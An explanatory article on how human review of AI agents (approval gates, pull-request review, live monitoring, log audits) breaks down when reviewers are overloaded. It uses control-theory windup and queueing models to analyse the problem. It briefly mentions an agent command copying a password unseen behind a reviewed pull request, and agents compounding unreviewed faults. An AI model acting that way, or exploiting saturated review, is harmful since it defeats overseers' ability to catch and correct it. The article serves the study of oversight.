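# What happens to human oversight of AI agents when reviewers run out of capacity

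## How people review AI agents, and what can give way when there is too much to review

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing files, rather than only answering questions. Most current agents combine a large language model with ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes the cycle in which such an agent works. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, the model takes in the result, and the cycle repeats. A single action within the cycle, such as opening a file, is called a tool call.

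Human oversight means that people watch what an agent does and step in when it goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release cannot replace oversight, because developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. But they note that agents generate actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

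### Four ways to check an agent

The most direct method is the approval gate, where an agent must stop until a person allows or refuses its next action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have independently come to require a recorded human decision before consequential actions. They place the gates differently. The coding agent Claude Code asks before every action in its default mode, while OpenAI's Codex asks only before an action that would reach outside its sandbox (a sealed-off working area). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares these products and also covers systems in which people approve a whole plan or write their own rules about what needs permission.

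Instead, people can review the result after the agent finishes. In software, the result is usually a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs* that a pull request doesn't show which files the agent read, which commands it ran, or what it did when its tests failed. That information is only in the agent's log. A reviewer who reads the code carefully can therefore miss a command that copied a password.

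A person can also watch the agent while it runs and interrupt when something looks wrong, or audit a sample of its logs afterwards. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who audited samples of an AI learning assistant's logs for three months. The assistant talked with 159 students, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week.

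The amount of reviewing these methods require depends on how much an agent does in a day. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The average session contained 9.2 requests from the developer and 101.4 tool calls, and the average request took the agent 4.3 minutes. If a developer ran three such sessions in a day, the agent would receive about 28 requests, work for about two hours, and make about 300 tool calls, or one every 24 seconds while running.

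If the developer approves each action, they make 300 decisions for two hours of agent work, which takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each or five hours at a minute each. Reviewing finished work means reading 28 results, or three if the developer reads one set of changes per session, though each of these takes far longer to read than a single command. Watching the agent involves no fixed number of decisions but takes the full two hours. The developer will probably step in once or twice, since users interrupted 4.5% of turns in Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues' *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions. An auditor who samples one action in twenty has 15 to read.

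Sessions varied widely around the average. Zhu and colleagues' median session had one request and 25 tool calls, while one session in a hundred had more than 1,400 tool calls. Their sample is narrow because the developers were recording their own use, but other studies report figures of the same order of magnitude. The totals in *SWE-chat* work out to roughly 110 tool calls per session, and Richards and colleagues count an average of 45.6 per run of GitHub's cloud agent, with each run answering a single request.

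A single agent that has to wait for permission cannot overload its reviewer, because it sits idle until the person responds. Work can outpace review when someone runs several agents at once, when many people's agents send work to the same few reviewers, or when the user turns off the approval requirement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's own product, let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to watching, not as a loss of oversight. That may well be right, but interruption rates don't measure how many problems users missed.

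Other users still have the agent ask for approval but stop reading what they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Ignorance of the risks does not seem to explain this, since developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did it more often than those who did not. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the 61% is not a reliable estimate for the profession. Some quick approvals are also reasonable, because many of the actions are harmless and an experienced developer can recognise a routine file search at a glance.

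### Oversight as a feedback loop

All four methods have the same structure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It models oversight as a control loop, in which a person keeps adjusting their actions based on what earlier ones achieved. The overseer observes the system, judges what they see against the goals of oversight, and decides whether to intervene. An intervention changes what the system does, and the overseer then observes the new behavior.

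In their worked example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist notices a wrong mark, judges that it endangers the patient, and overrides it. Meanwhile, a clinical safety officer tracks the tool's errors across many scans, and the hospital may suspend its use for some groups of patients. There are at least two review loops, a fast one for each scan and a slow one for the tool's overall performance. A software firm has the same arrangement when a developer rejects one of an agent's commands and a security team later changes which commands the agent may run.

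Oversight can fail at any step. The reviewer must have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and practical means to act. Gaube and colleagues treat the observing part as signal detection, where the reviewer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The reviewer can err by letting a harmful item through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false alarm).

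The methods of review differ mainly in how soon a reviewer's judgment can affect what the agent does. At a gate, the reviewer can stop an action before it happens. Someone watching the agent can step in within seconds or minutes, while an audit may take weeks to lead to a change. For the tutors whom Faas and colleagues studied, feedback rarely led to a change. The lecturer used it to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their comments made any difference.

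Faas and colleagues also object to counting approval gates as oversight. Drawing on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, they distinguish a person whose consent the process needs in order to produce anything from a person who stands outside the process and can correct it. On this view, only the second person is overseeing, and a gate that people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Most companies use the word "oversight" more loosely, but the objection matters for anyone who measures it by counting approvals, because a recorded approval shows that someone pressed a button but not whether they exercised judgment first.

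### 400 items a day and time for 300

Reviewer capacity is the number of items a group of reviewers can check properly in a given time, and it limits how fast any process that depends on their review can run. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two programs that pick out an agent's risky actions for a human to check, one picking five actions a day and the other five hundred. In Turan's account, the person with five requests reads every one, while the person with five hundred is tired by the three-hundredth harmless request and in the habit of clicking "approve". Turan suggests that most people would nevertheless call the second arrangement safer. The evidence for this tiring effect is a simulation with an assumed rate of tiring, not a study of reviewers. Whatever the real rate, a capacity figure means little unless we know how carefully each item is meant to be read.

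Review coverage is the share of items that at least one person reviews. Review depth is how carefully a reviewer examines each item they open. Reviewers reach saturation when they are already giving all the correction they can, so extra work brings no extra correction.

Take a team of ten reviewers who each have six hours a day for reading. A proper review takes 12 minutes, so the team's capacity is 300 items a day. Its company's agents now start to produce 400. Every item that arrives has to end up somewhere:

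*arrivals = items reviewed + items passed unread + items refused + growth of the backlog*

The number of items reviewed, multiplied by the minutes spent on each, cannot exceed the team's 3,600 minutes. When 400 items arrive, at least one of four things has to change.

| What gives way | Items read per day | Minutes per item | Waiting after five days | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
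| Items wait longer | 300 | 12 | 500 | A queue that grows by 100 a day |
| Each item gets less reading | 400 | 9 | 0 | Record output, full coverage |
| Some items pass unread | 300 | 12 | 0 | 400 items closed every day |
| The team refuses new work | 300 | 12 | 0 | Everything reviewed, on time |

If the items wait in a queue, the manager learns about the problem almost at once. An item that arrives at the end of the first week has 500 others ahead of it and will wait more than a day and a half. After four weeks the queue holds 2,000 items and the wait is close to seven working days. The quality of the reviews does not drop, and as long as nothing goes live without approval, a harmful item does no damage while it waits.

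When reviewers spend less time reading each item, a fault that takes eleven minutes to find will now get through every time. The change still looks like an improvement, because output rises by a third and every item carries a reviewer's name. The only sign of the problem on the dashboard is a fall in minutes per item, if the dashboard includes that figure. Even then, the time between opening an item and approving it is a poor measure of reading, since the reviewer may have spent part of it away from their desk.

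Letting some items through unread can be a sensible policy, for instance when a rule approves changes to documentation automatically. Coverage falls to 75%, but the manager will see this only if the total includes automatic approvals. Average review time stays at 12 minutes because the software computes it only from the items people read. If two items in a hundred are faulty and the unread ones are no better than the rest, two faulty items get through each day.

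Refusing work protects both coverage and depth. But it leaves agents idle and delays projects, which shows up in other people's figures, and some colleagues will look for a way around the reviewers.

A flat backlog is weak evidence that reviewers are keeping up, because a backlog grows only when items are left waiting. The other responses close each item the same day or never let it in, so the backlog stays at zero while the team remains 100 proper reviews short every day. When reviewers skim items or approve them unread, undiscovered faults build up in the company's product, and no counter tracks those. Real teams will also mix the responses, letting a queue grow until someone complains and then skimming to clear it.

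### "Oversight saturation" as a failure nobody notices

Reid and colleagues list this condition among the ways systems of several agents can fail. They distinguish a risk factor, agents acting faster than people can scrutinise, from the failure it makes possible, which they call "oversight saturation". The volume of activity overwhelms reviewers' attention and compounds with each agent an organisation adds. Reviewers come to over-trust the automated output and stop forming their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests make them less careful until they approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over time they may lose the skills the job requires.

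All of these make review shallower, which is the main reason the condition is hard to see. Reid and colleagues warn that it can be active long before any specific failure gets through. If two items in a hundred are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is still right 98 times in a hundred, so on most days an inattentive team and an attentive one will produce nearly identical records.

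The controls listed in the entry follow from this. An organisation can cap each reviewer's load and track how long items wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how many they approve per hour and how often they overrule the agent. It can also plant known errors among the items, count how many the reviewers catch, and compare that with how many people catch when they have enough time. Of these measures, planted errors come closest to testing whether reviewers notice real mistakes. When the load passes the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The entry gives no figure for the load at which scrutiny starts to fail.

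Engineers use "saturation" in a slightly different sense. A saturated valve is fully open and still delivers its full flow, whereas an overloaded reviewer may correct less than a fresh one. But some controllers keep accumulating a demand for correction while their output is at its limit, a fault called windup, and then overcorrect once they can act again. Saturated oversight may similarly store up error, in queues or in undiscovered faults, and then overcorrect, with restrictions that continue or tighten after the error that prompted them has shrunk. Storing up error and overcorrecting need separate evidence, because reviewers who have lowered their standards may forget what they let through, in which case faults accumulate without a stored demand for correction.

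## What control theory says about a controller at its limit

Windup is a fault of one very common type of controller, and human review can suffer from it only where review works in a similar way. A car's cruise control has all the relevant parts. The driver chooses a speed, called the setpoint. The controller measures the actual speed and subtracts it from the setpoint to get the error. It then sends a command to the actuator, the device that makes a physical change, which in this case is the throttle. The engine, car and road together are the process, and a hill is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the speed away from the setpoint.

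### Why controllers add up past error

The simplest controller sends a command proportional to the current error. A car on cruise control needs extra throttle for as long as it climbs a hill, but a proportional controller gives extra throttle only while the car is too slow, so the car climbs the whole hill below its set speed. Åström and Murray (2020), in the standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, simulate a process in which a proportional gain of 1 leaves a permanent error of 50%. Raising the gain makes the controller react more strongly, which reduces the error to 33% at a gain of 2 and 17% at a gain of 5. It also makes the system oscillate, and at a gain of 8 their example becomes unstable.

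Operators of early controllers dealt with the leftover error by hand, adding a fixed amount to the command until the error disappeared. The integral term automates this. It adds up all past error and includes the total in the command:

*u(t) = kₚ · e(t) + kᵢ · ∫ e(τ) dτ*

In this proportional-integral (PI) controller, *u* is the command, *e* is the error, and the gains *kₚ* and *kᵢ* set how strongly the controller responds to present error and to accumulated past error. Many controllers, called PID controllers, add a derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing, but that term is not used in what follows. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, China, where 94.4% of all controllers were PI.

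The integral term removes the leftover error. Suppose the system settled with a constant command and a constant, nonzero error. The sum of that error would keep growing, so the command would keep growing too and couldn't be constant. If the system settles at all, the error must therefore be zero. This is true whatever the weight of the car or the slope of the hill, which is why the method is so useful. A proportional controller with the right fixed addition could also reach zero error, but choosing that addition would require precise knowledge of the process.

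However, the argument assumes that a larger command produces a larger effect, which is no longer true once the throttle is fully open. The car can then settle at a constant speed below the setpoint. The error that was supposed to disappear keeps adding to the sum, so the command keeps growing.

### What happens at the limit

Åström and Murray simulate this with a car that meets a 6° slope after five seconds. The slope is steep enough that the car falls well short of its set speed even with the throttle fully open. It regains speed slowly because the engine produces only slightly more force than the hill demands. The error reaches zero at 25 seconds, when a driver would ease off. But the integral has been growing for twenty seconds, so the command is still above what the throttle can deliver, and the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots its set speed by a wide margin and settles only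 at 40 seconds.

Engineers say the feedback loop is open during saturation. The controller still measures the speed and computes a command, but small changes in the command no longer affect the car. This is true while the car is too slow and for some time after it has become too fast.

Windup also happens in buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes it as the most frequently documented problem with integral action. In its example, the heating plant shuts down from 22:00 to 06:00, but the controller stays on with a setpoint of 21 °C. The room is too cold all night, and the controller adds up eight hours of error that it can't correct while the plant is off. After the restart, it holds the valve open long enough to overheat the room. The review's preferred remedy is to switch off the controller whenever the plant is off.

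In a smaller example, a process has a target output of 1, and its output is the actuator's effort plus a disturbance, *y = u + d*. The controller has only an integral term, *I*. At each step, the effort *u* is set to *I* or 1.2, whichever is smaller, and *I* then rises by 0.2 times the error. The system starts in balance with *I* = 1. A disturbance of −1 then arrives and lasts for ten steps.

| Step | Disturbance | *I* without protection | Output without protection | *I* if frozen at the limit | Output if frozen |
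|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −1 | 2.48 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0 | 2.64 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 0 | 2.36 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 47 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 54 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

From the second step, the actuator is at its limit and the output is stuck at 0.2. The error is 0.8, so *I* rises by 0.16 per step, with no effect on the output, and reaches 2.64 by the time the disturbance ends. The output then jumps to 1.2. The error is now −0.2, which lowers *I* by only 0.04 per step, so *I* takes 36 steps to fall to 1.2. The output stays 20% above target throughout those steps, after which the correction begins to ease. In total, the output spends 43 steps more than 5% above target after a ten-step disturbance.

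If the controller instead freezes *I* while the actuator is at its limit, the error falls below 5% in seven steps.

The unprotected controller overshoots so much because *I* starts at 1 and eventually returns to 1, so the errors it adds up must cancel out. The shortfall during the disturbance totals 8.2 (one step of 1 and nine steps of 0.8), so the overshoot afterwards must also total 8.2. In effect, the controller makes up for every unit of missing output with a unit of excess output, whether or not anyone can use it. With the freeze, the shortfall is still 8.2 but the overshoot totals only 1.

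Each extra step of saturation adds 0.16 to *I*, and each later step removes 0.04, so the overshoot lasts four steps longer for every extra step at the limit. After a disturbance of five steps, 16 steps pass before the correction eases, and after one of twenty steps, 76 pass. These ratios depend on the numbers chosen here. More generally, IEEE's *Windup* lists three things that make windup worse: a longer saturation, a higher integral gain, and a larger gap between what the controller commands and what the actuator delivers.

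Overshoot can also turn into repeated swings. The chapter *PID Control* in Åström and Hägglund's textbook *Advanced PID Control* (2006) simulates a process that accumulates whatever the actuator puts into it, as a tank accumulates water. After a large change of setpoint, the actuator swings from one limit to the other several times before the system settles, because each overshoot is big enough to saturate the actuator in the opposite direction.

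### How engineers prevent windup

Some of the earliest integral controllers didn't suffer from windup. According to *PID Control*, a motor drove the valve directly, so the valve's position was the stored sum, and the sum stopped growing when the valve hit its stop. Windup became possible when designers stored the sum separately, such as in an electronic circuit or a computer's memory, where it could grow without the valve moving. Manufacturers of analogue controllers found various remedies but often treated them as trade secrets, so engineers had to rediscover the problem when they moved to digital controllers. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) collects the improvised schemes and gives a general procedure that covers them.

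Clamping is the bluntest method. The controller caps its stored term so that the command can never go beyond what the actuator can deliver. In the worked example, *I* could never rise above 1.2, and the output would come within 5% of target in seven steps. Nobody has to choose any settings, but someone has to know where the limit is. (The terminology is messy. Some engineers use "clamping" for the next method instead.)

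Conditional integration switches the adding up on and off according to a rule. The obvious rule is to stop whenever the actuator is at its limit, but *PID Control* points out that this can leave the controller stuck with a permanent error. In the worked example, the controller freezes *I* when it reaches 1.2. The actuator is still at its limit when the disturbance ends, so *I* stays frozen and the output remains 20% too high forever. A proportional term lowers the command as soon as the output is too high, which can free the controller if it lowers the command enough. A better rule is to stop adding only when the addition would push the command further past the limit, so that *I* can fall during saturation but can't rise. The freeze in the table uses this rule.

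Back-calculation doesn't switch anything off. The controller compares the command it computed, *v*, with the effort the actuator actually delivered, *u*, and uses the difference to correct the stored term at every step:

*Iₖ₊₁ = Iₖ + kᵢ·h·eₖ + (h / Tₜ)·(uₖ − vₖ)*

The first two terms are ordinary integration, where *h* is the time between steps. The last term is zero in normal operation because the actuator delivers what the controller commands. During saturation, *v* is larger than *u*, so the last term is negative and pulls *I* back towards the limit. The tracking time *Tₜ* sets how quickly this happens.

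With a tracking time of two steps, *I* in the worked example levels off at about 1.52 instead of climbing to 2.64, because at that point the correction removes the 0.16 that the error adds at each step. After the disturbance ends, the output comes within 5% of target in nine steps, which is slightly slower than with a hard cap but much faster than 43 steps.

Making the tracking time too short can erase information the controller needs. The integral term stores how much effort the process requires in normal conditions. Calerga's teaching module *PID Windup* shows that a brief measurement error can push the command past the limit for an instant, and a fast reset then erases that stored term.

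How fast a controller should reset its stored term depends on what caused the saturation. In *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026) simulated eight combinations of method and tuning on processes with a lag and a delay. When a temporary disturbance caused the saturation, the usual rule of thumb for the tracking time made the reset too slow in most conditions. In one example, a better choice reduced the accumulated error by 38%. But when the setpoint was out of reach, the same rule was usually the best option, and capping the stored term immediately could do far worse. At high levels of saturation, the wrong choice produced up to fifteen times the error of the best one. They conclude that no single method is best in all cases.

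The correction used in back-calculation also solves the problem of handover between a person and an automatic controller. Suppose an operator takes over in the worked example, with no disturbance, and holds the effort at 1.1 for 20 steps. The output is 0.1 too high throughout, so the controller, though disconnected, lowers *I* by 0.02 at each step, from 1 to 0.6. When the operator switches back to automatic, the effort drops from 1.1 to 0.6 and the output falls 40% below target. Åström and Murray solve this by feeding the operator's setting into the controller as if it were the actuator's limit, so that *I* follows that setting. With a tracking time of two steps, *I* would be about 1.06 when the operator hands back control, and the effort would barely change.

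Windup can occur in one controller because another has reached its limit. In many plants, an outer controller chooses the setpoint for an inner one, which operates the actuator. If the inner controller saturates, the error persists and the outer controller keeps pushing the setpoint further. IEEE therefore recommends coordinating anti-windup between the two. The two controllers resemble the fast and slow review loops that Gaube and colleagues describe. A security team that sets the rules for agents could keep tightening them because incidents continue, unaware that the reviewers who apply the rules have no time left.

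### Error stored in the process, demand stored in the controller

None of these methods makes the actuator stronger. The two output columns in the table are identical through step 11. With or without protection, the output is at 0.2 for nine steps, and only a higher limit would help. *Integrator Anti-windup*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, makes the same point about an electric motor. Anti-windup prevents the large overshoots, but the motor still takes longer to reach its speed because of a physical limit.

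Two different things can accumulate during saturation. Lecture slides by Johansson, from the Swedish university KTH, note that both the controller's internal values and those of the process can "wind up" while the loop is open. In the worked example only the controller stores anything. The process has no memory, and the output is correct again as soon as the effort is. Many real processes do have memory, and a queue is the plainest case. In an exercise on web servers, Åström and Murray describe the length of a queue, *x*, with the equation

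*dx/dt = λ − μ*

where *λ* is the rate at which requests arrive and *μ* is the rate at which the server handles them. A PI controller keeps the queue near a chosen length by speeding up or slowing down the processor. If requests arrive faster than the processor can handle at full speed, the queue grows, and this is error stored in the process. The integral term grows as well, and this is demand stored in the controller.

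The difference matters most when the overload ends. The processor should then continue at full speed for a while, because the waiting requests still have to be handled. Running at full speed becomes overcorrection only if it continues after the queue has come down to its target, and anti-windup prevents only that overcorrection. Similarly, if the ten reviewers from the earlier example have 500 items waiting, they have good reason to keep working at full speed after the flow of new items slows down.

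In human review, the process stores error as a backlog or as faults in work that has already gone live. The controller's store would be any lasting measure that makes the organisation demand more correction, such as approval rules, thresholds for a second review, or standing orders to be stricter. A security team that adds one restriction every week that incidents exceed its target is applying integral action. If the reviewers who enforce the restrictions are already at capacity, each new one changes little, incidents stay above target, and the team adds another. If this continues for ten weeks before the load falls and reviewers can enforce everything, all ten restrictions take effect together.

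The early valve motors suggest that windup can occur only if there is a separate store. If an organisation responds to error only by having its reviewers try harder, the response stops growing when they have no more effort to give. Written rules are an obvious candidate for a separate store, because adding a rule takes no reviewer time at the moment someone writes it.

The comparison could also fail in two ways. First, an integral term adds up only the error that the controller measures. Faults that reviewers miss because they are skimming don't register as error, so they build up in the product without creating any stored demand. When someone discovers them all at once, the organisation may react strongly, but a purely proportional controller would also react strongly to a large, newly discovered error.

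Second, a stored term comes down only when the error changes sign. In the heating example, the room overheats, and this negative error brings the valve back. A company with a target of zero incidents can never have fewer incidents than its target, so under the same rule its restrictions would only tighten until someone removed them for another reason, such as complaints about delay. A real organisation may well count lost time as an error in the other direction, but it can do so only if somebody measures that time.

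### Processes that run away

The processes described so far either recover without help or keep the same error. In an unstable process, a deviation grows by itself, as when a broomstick balanced on a hand starts to tip. Saturation is more dangerous here because waiting is no longer safe.

Suppose a deviation grows by 10% at each step, and the actuator can remove at most one unit per step. A deviation of 9 grows to 9.9 and the actuator brings it down to 8.9, so the system is recovering. A deviation of 11 grows to 12.1, and even at full effort the actuator only gets it down to 11.1. At exactly 10, growth and correction balance. Above 10, no controller can bring the system back with this actuator, with or without anti-windup. Delay can push a recoverable deviation past this limit. If the actuator does nothing for three steps, a deviation of 8 grows to about 10.6.

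*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, states that a controller with limited power can stabilise an unstable system only from starting points within some region. The limit may be on how far the actuator moves or on how fast. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft that was unstable by design, small pilot commands produce an orderly response. Larger commands drive the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and a slight increase beyond that makes the aircraft diverge. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in February 1989 after unstable oscillations in which its actuators reached their limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a Gripen with the new design had an accident in 1993 from similar causes.

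Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl reactor. At low power, more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Operating rules therefore prohibited sustained running below 700 megawatts of heat, but on the night of the accident the operators held the reactor at about 200. They had also withdrawn most of the control rods, leaving six to eight where the rules required at least 30, and had disabled several automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the controller inserted all three of its available banks of rods at maximum speed. Stein describes this as "too little control authority, applied too slowly". His estimate of the growth rate implies that power doubled about every third to half a second, and it peaked at perhaps 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. He stresses that this is his own, much simplified interpretation, and that an analysis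 from another angle would give more weight to other causes. But the control argument, that the operators had used up most of their room for correction before they needed it, doesn't depend on the details.

Whether review of AI agents controls an unstable process is an empirical question. If missed faults don't produce new ones, a week of overload adds only the faults missed that week. If agents build on each other's faulty work and create new faults, the same week could leave more faults than reviewers working at full capacity could ever remove. The growth rate of missed faults would then matter more than the size of the overload.

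### Four signs of windup

If saturated review behaves like a saturated controller, the evidence should contain four patterns:

1. The demand for correction grows during saturation. In the worked example *I* rises from 1.2 to 2.64 while the effort delivered stays at 1.2. In an organisation, rules or orders would keep tightening although the reviewers can do no more.
2. Correction outlasts the error. The disturbance ends after step 10, and the effort remains at its maximum for another 36 steps.
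3. Longer saturation brings longer overshoot. Doubling the disturbance from ten steps to twenty raises the delay before correction eases from 36 steps to 76.
4. A controller that receives information about its limit overshoots less. Freezing the stored term at the limit shortens the time spent more than 5% above target from 43 steps to 7.

The second sign is weak evidence by itself, because controllers also overshoot for reasons other than saturation. A high integral gain causes oscillation even without it. Even a well-behaved controller needs time to withdraw its correction. With no limit on the actuator, the example's output would jump to 89% above target when the disturbance ended and take 13 steps to come within 5% of target. That overshoot is far higher than the saturated controller's, but also much shorter. An organisation that stays strict for a month after an incident may just be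 slow to collect data, or may have good reason to think the danger has not passed.

The third sign, a long correction that gets longer with the time spent at the limit, separates these explanations better because it is much more specific to windup than a large reaction is. Without an actuator limit, lengthening the disturbance to 100 steps would increase the overshoot only from 13 steps to 14, because the controller has already found the right effort and has no error left to accumulate. With the limit and no protection against windup, the overshoot rises from 43 steps to 403. In records from real organisations, though, longer overloads also leave larger backlogs and more damage, which justify longer correction. The excess correction therefore has to be timed from when the error is gone, including any backlog or damage, rather than from when the overload ends.

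The fourth sign is closest to an experiment, because what the controller receives changes while the overload stays the same. It requires comparing organisations that adjust their demands to what reviewers can deliver with otherwise similar ones that don't, and such comparisons are probably rare.

When a controller reaches its limit and the error persists, the correction it demands grows. Overloaded reviewers may instead lower their standards, and then they demand less correction. In control terms, the setpoint has drifted towards the output, so error doesn't build up as windup and there is no later overshoot to reveal the change.

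## What models of queues and tiring reviewers predict

Overloaded reviewers may fall behind, slow down or lower their standards. Models can show what would follow from each response, but not how reviewers actually respond. In the simplest models, a reviewer always works at the same speed and with the same care.

### A reviewer of constant speed

Suppose items arrive at random moments, on average *λ* per hour, and a single reviewer can check *μ* per hour. Review times also vary at random around their average. In queueing theory's standard model of this situation, the mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

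*W = 1 / (μ − λ)*

A reviewer who needs 12 minutes per item on average can check five an hour, which gives these figures:

| Load | Arrivals per hour | Mean time until reviewed | Average number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 24 minutes | 1 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 2 hours | 9 |
| 99% | 4.95 | 20 hours | 99 |

The last column follows from Little's law, under which the average number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there.

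An item takes fifty times longer at 99% load than at 50%, although the load has less than doubled and the reviewer still has a little spare time. The reviewer can't work ahead in a quiet hour, so that time is lost and the items that arrive in a busy hour still have to wait. A long wait is therefore weak evidence that a team is saturated, since the team may just have too little slack to absorb random variation.

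Waits also depend on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the mean wait before a review begins:

*W_q = ρ / (1 − ρ) · (1 + c²) / 2 · m*

The load is *ρ*, the average time per item is *m*, and *c²* is the variance of that time divided by its squared mean. In the simple queue above, *c²* is 1, and adding *m* for the review itself gives the first formula.

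They apply this to a team that can either do tasks by hand or check drafts written by AI. In their example, a manual task takes an hour and varies little. Checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes the check and later needs repair, which takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. Including repairs, the AI route takes an average of 51 minutes of human time per task. Yet when one task arrives every two hours, the mean wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes by hand, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. The AI route gives shorter waits only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

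With the same numbers, reviewers who cut their checks from 30 minutes to 20 save ten minutes per draft, but each additional error that escapes adds 140 minutes of work for them later. Skimming therefore increases their total workload once the share of drafts with an escaped error rises above about 22%. This assumes that the same team repairs the errors. If another team or the customers have to deal with the errors, reviewers who skim will notice only the time they save.

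### How long a backlog lasts

Above 100% load there is no average wait to calculate, because the queue keeps growing. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems, tracks the backlog with one rule:

*Bₜ₊₁ = max(0, Bₜ + Aₜ − R)*

Tomorrow's backlog is today's backlog plus the new arrivals *A* minus the review capacity *R*, and it can't fall below zero.

The team of ten from earlier can properly review 300 items a day. If 400 arrive every day for ten days and the team lets the excess wait, the backlog reaches 1,000. If arrivals then fall to 250 a day, the team can clear 50 old items a day and needs another 20 days to catch up. An item that arrives at the peak waits more than three days, and the average wait across the 30 days is about 1.7 days.

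More generally,

*recovery time = length of overload × excess arrivals / spare capacity*

Small differences in spare capacity change the clearing time most when there is little of it. If arrivals fell only to 290 a day, the same backlog would take 100 days to clear, and at 300 it would stay at 1,000 indefinitely. Arrivals have to stay below the team's capacity for a while to clear the backlog, though a manager may expect the problem to go away once they return to a level the team can handle.

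A longer overload also takes longer to recover from. Twenty days at 400 items a day would leave a backlog of 2,000, which would take 40 days to clear. The long recovery resembles the third sign of windup, but none of it is overcorrection, because the waiting items still need review.

All of this assumes that the overload ends. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review, shows that when demand grows at a steady compound rate and capacity doesn't, the backlog can stay bounded only if the share of items admitted to review shrinks towards zero at the same rate. If the agents' output doubled every year while the team stayed at 300 reviews a day, coverage would fall from 75% to 38% after one year, 19% after two and 9% after three. Hiring or faster tools can postpone this only for as long as they keep pace with the agents.

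### A reviewer who slows down

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, drop the assumption of constant speed. They model a human operator, such as someone supervising drones, whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. The operator's state *x* lies between 0 and 1 and follows the equation

*dx/dt = (b − x) / τ*

where *b* is 1 while the operator works and 0 while they rest. The state climbs towards 1 during work and sinks towards 0 during rest, so it roughly measures the share of recent time spent working. The time constant *τ* sets how far back "recent" reaches. If *τ* is three hours, a fully rested operator who works for three hours without a break reaches a state of 63%.

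An item that the operator starts in state *x* takes time *S(x)* to review. This function may be U-shaped, since people can be slow when they have too little to do as well as too much. A scheduler decides when the operator gets the next item but can't interrupt a review. Savla and Frazzoli propose a threshold rule that releases the next item only when *x* is at or below a fixed value. Otherwise, the operator rests and the item waits rather than being refused.

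They prove that no other rule can sustain a higher arrival rate. The proof starts from a single cycle, in which the operator begins an item in some state, finishes it, and rests until the state returns to its starting level. A cycle takes long if it starts from a very low state, because the operator then has to rest for a long time afterwards, or from a very high state, because the review itself is slow. The starting state with the shortest cycle lies between these extremes and becomes the threshold.

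No schedule can process items faster than this cycle in the long run. Any schedule that returns the operator to their initial state can be rearranged into single-item cycles, so *n* items take at least *n* times the shortest cycle. A schedule that ends in a different state can save at most a fixed amount of time, so the saving per item shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. If items arrive faster than one per shortest cycle, the queue therefore grows without limit under any schedule.

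The threshold rule reaches this bound. As long as items are waiting, the operator soon starts each one exactly at the threshold and keeps repeating the shortest cycle. The queue stays finite at any arrival rate up to the bound.

The proof assumes identical items that arrive at regular intervals. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Activity-Dependent Server Performance* (Lin, La and Martins, 2019) proves the same kind of result for random arrivals, and the result holds even if performance doesn't decline steadily with activity. *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (Frazzoli and Savla, 2012) also shows that items of varying size allow a higher maximum throughput than identical items with the same average size.

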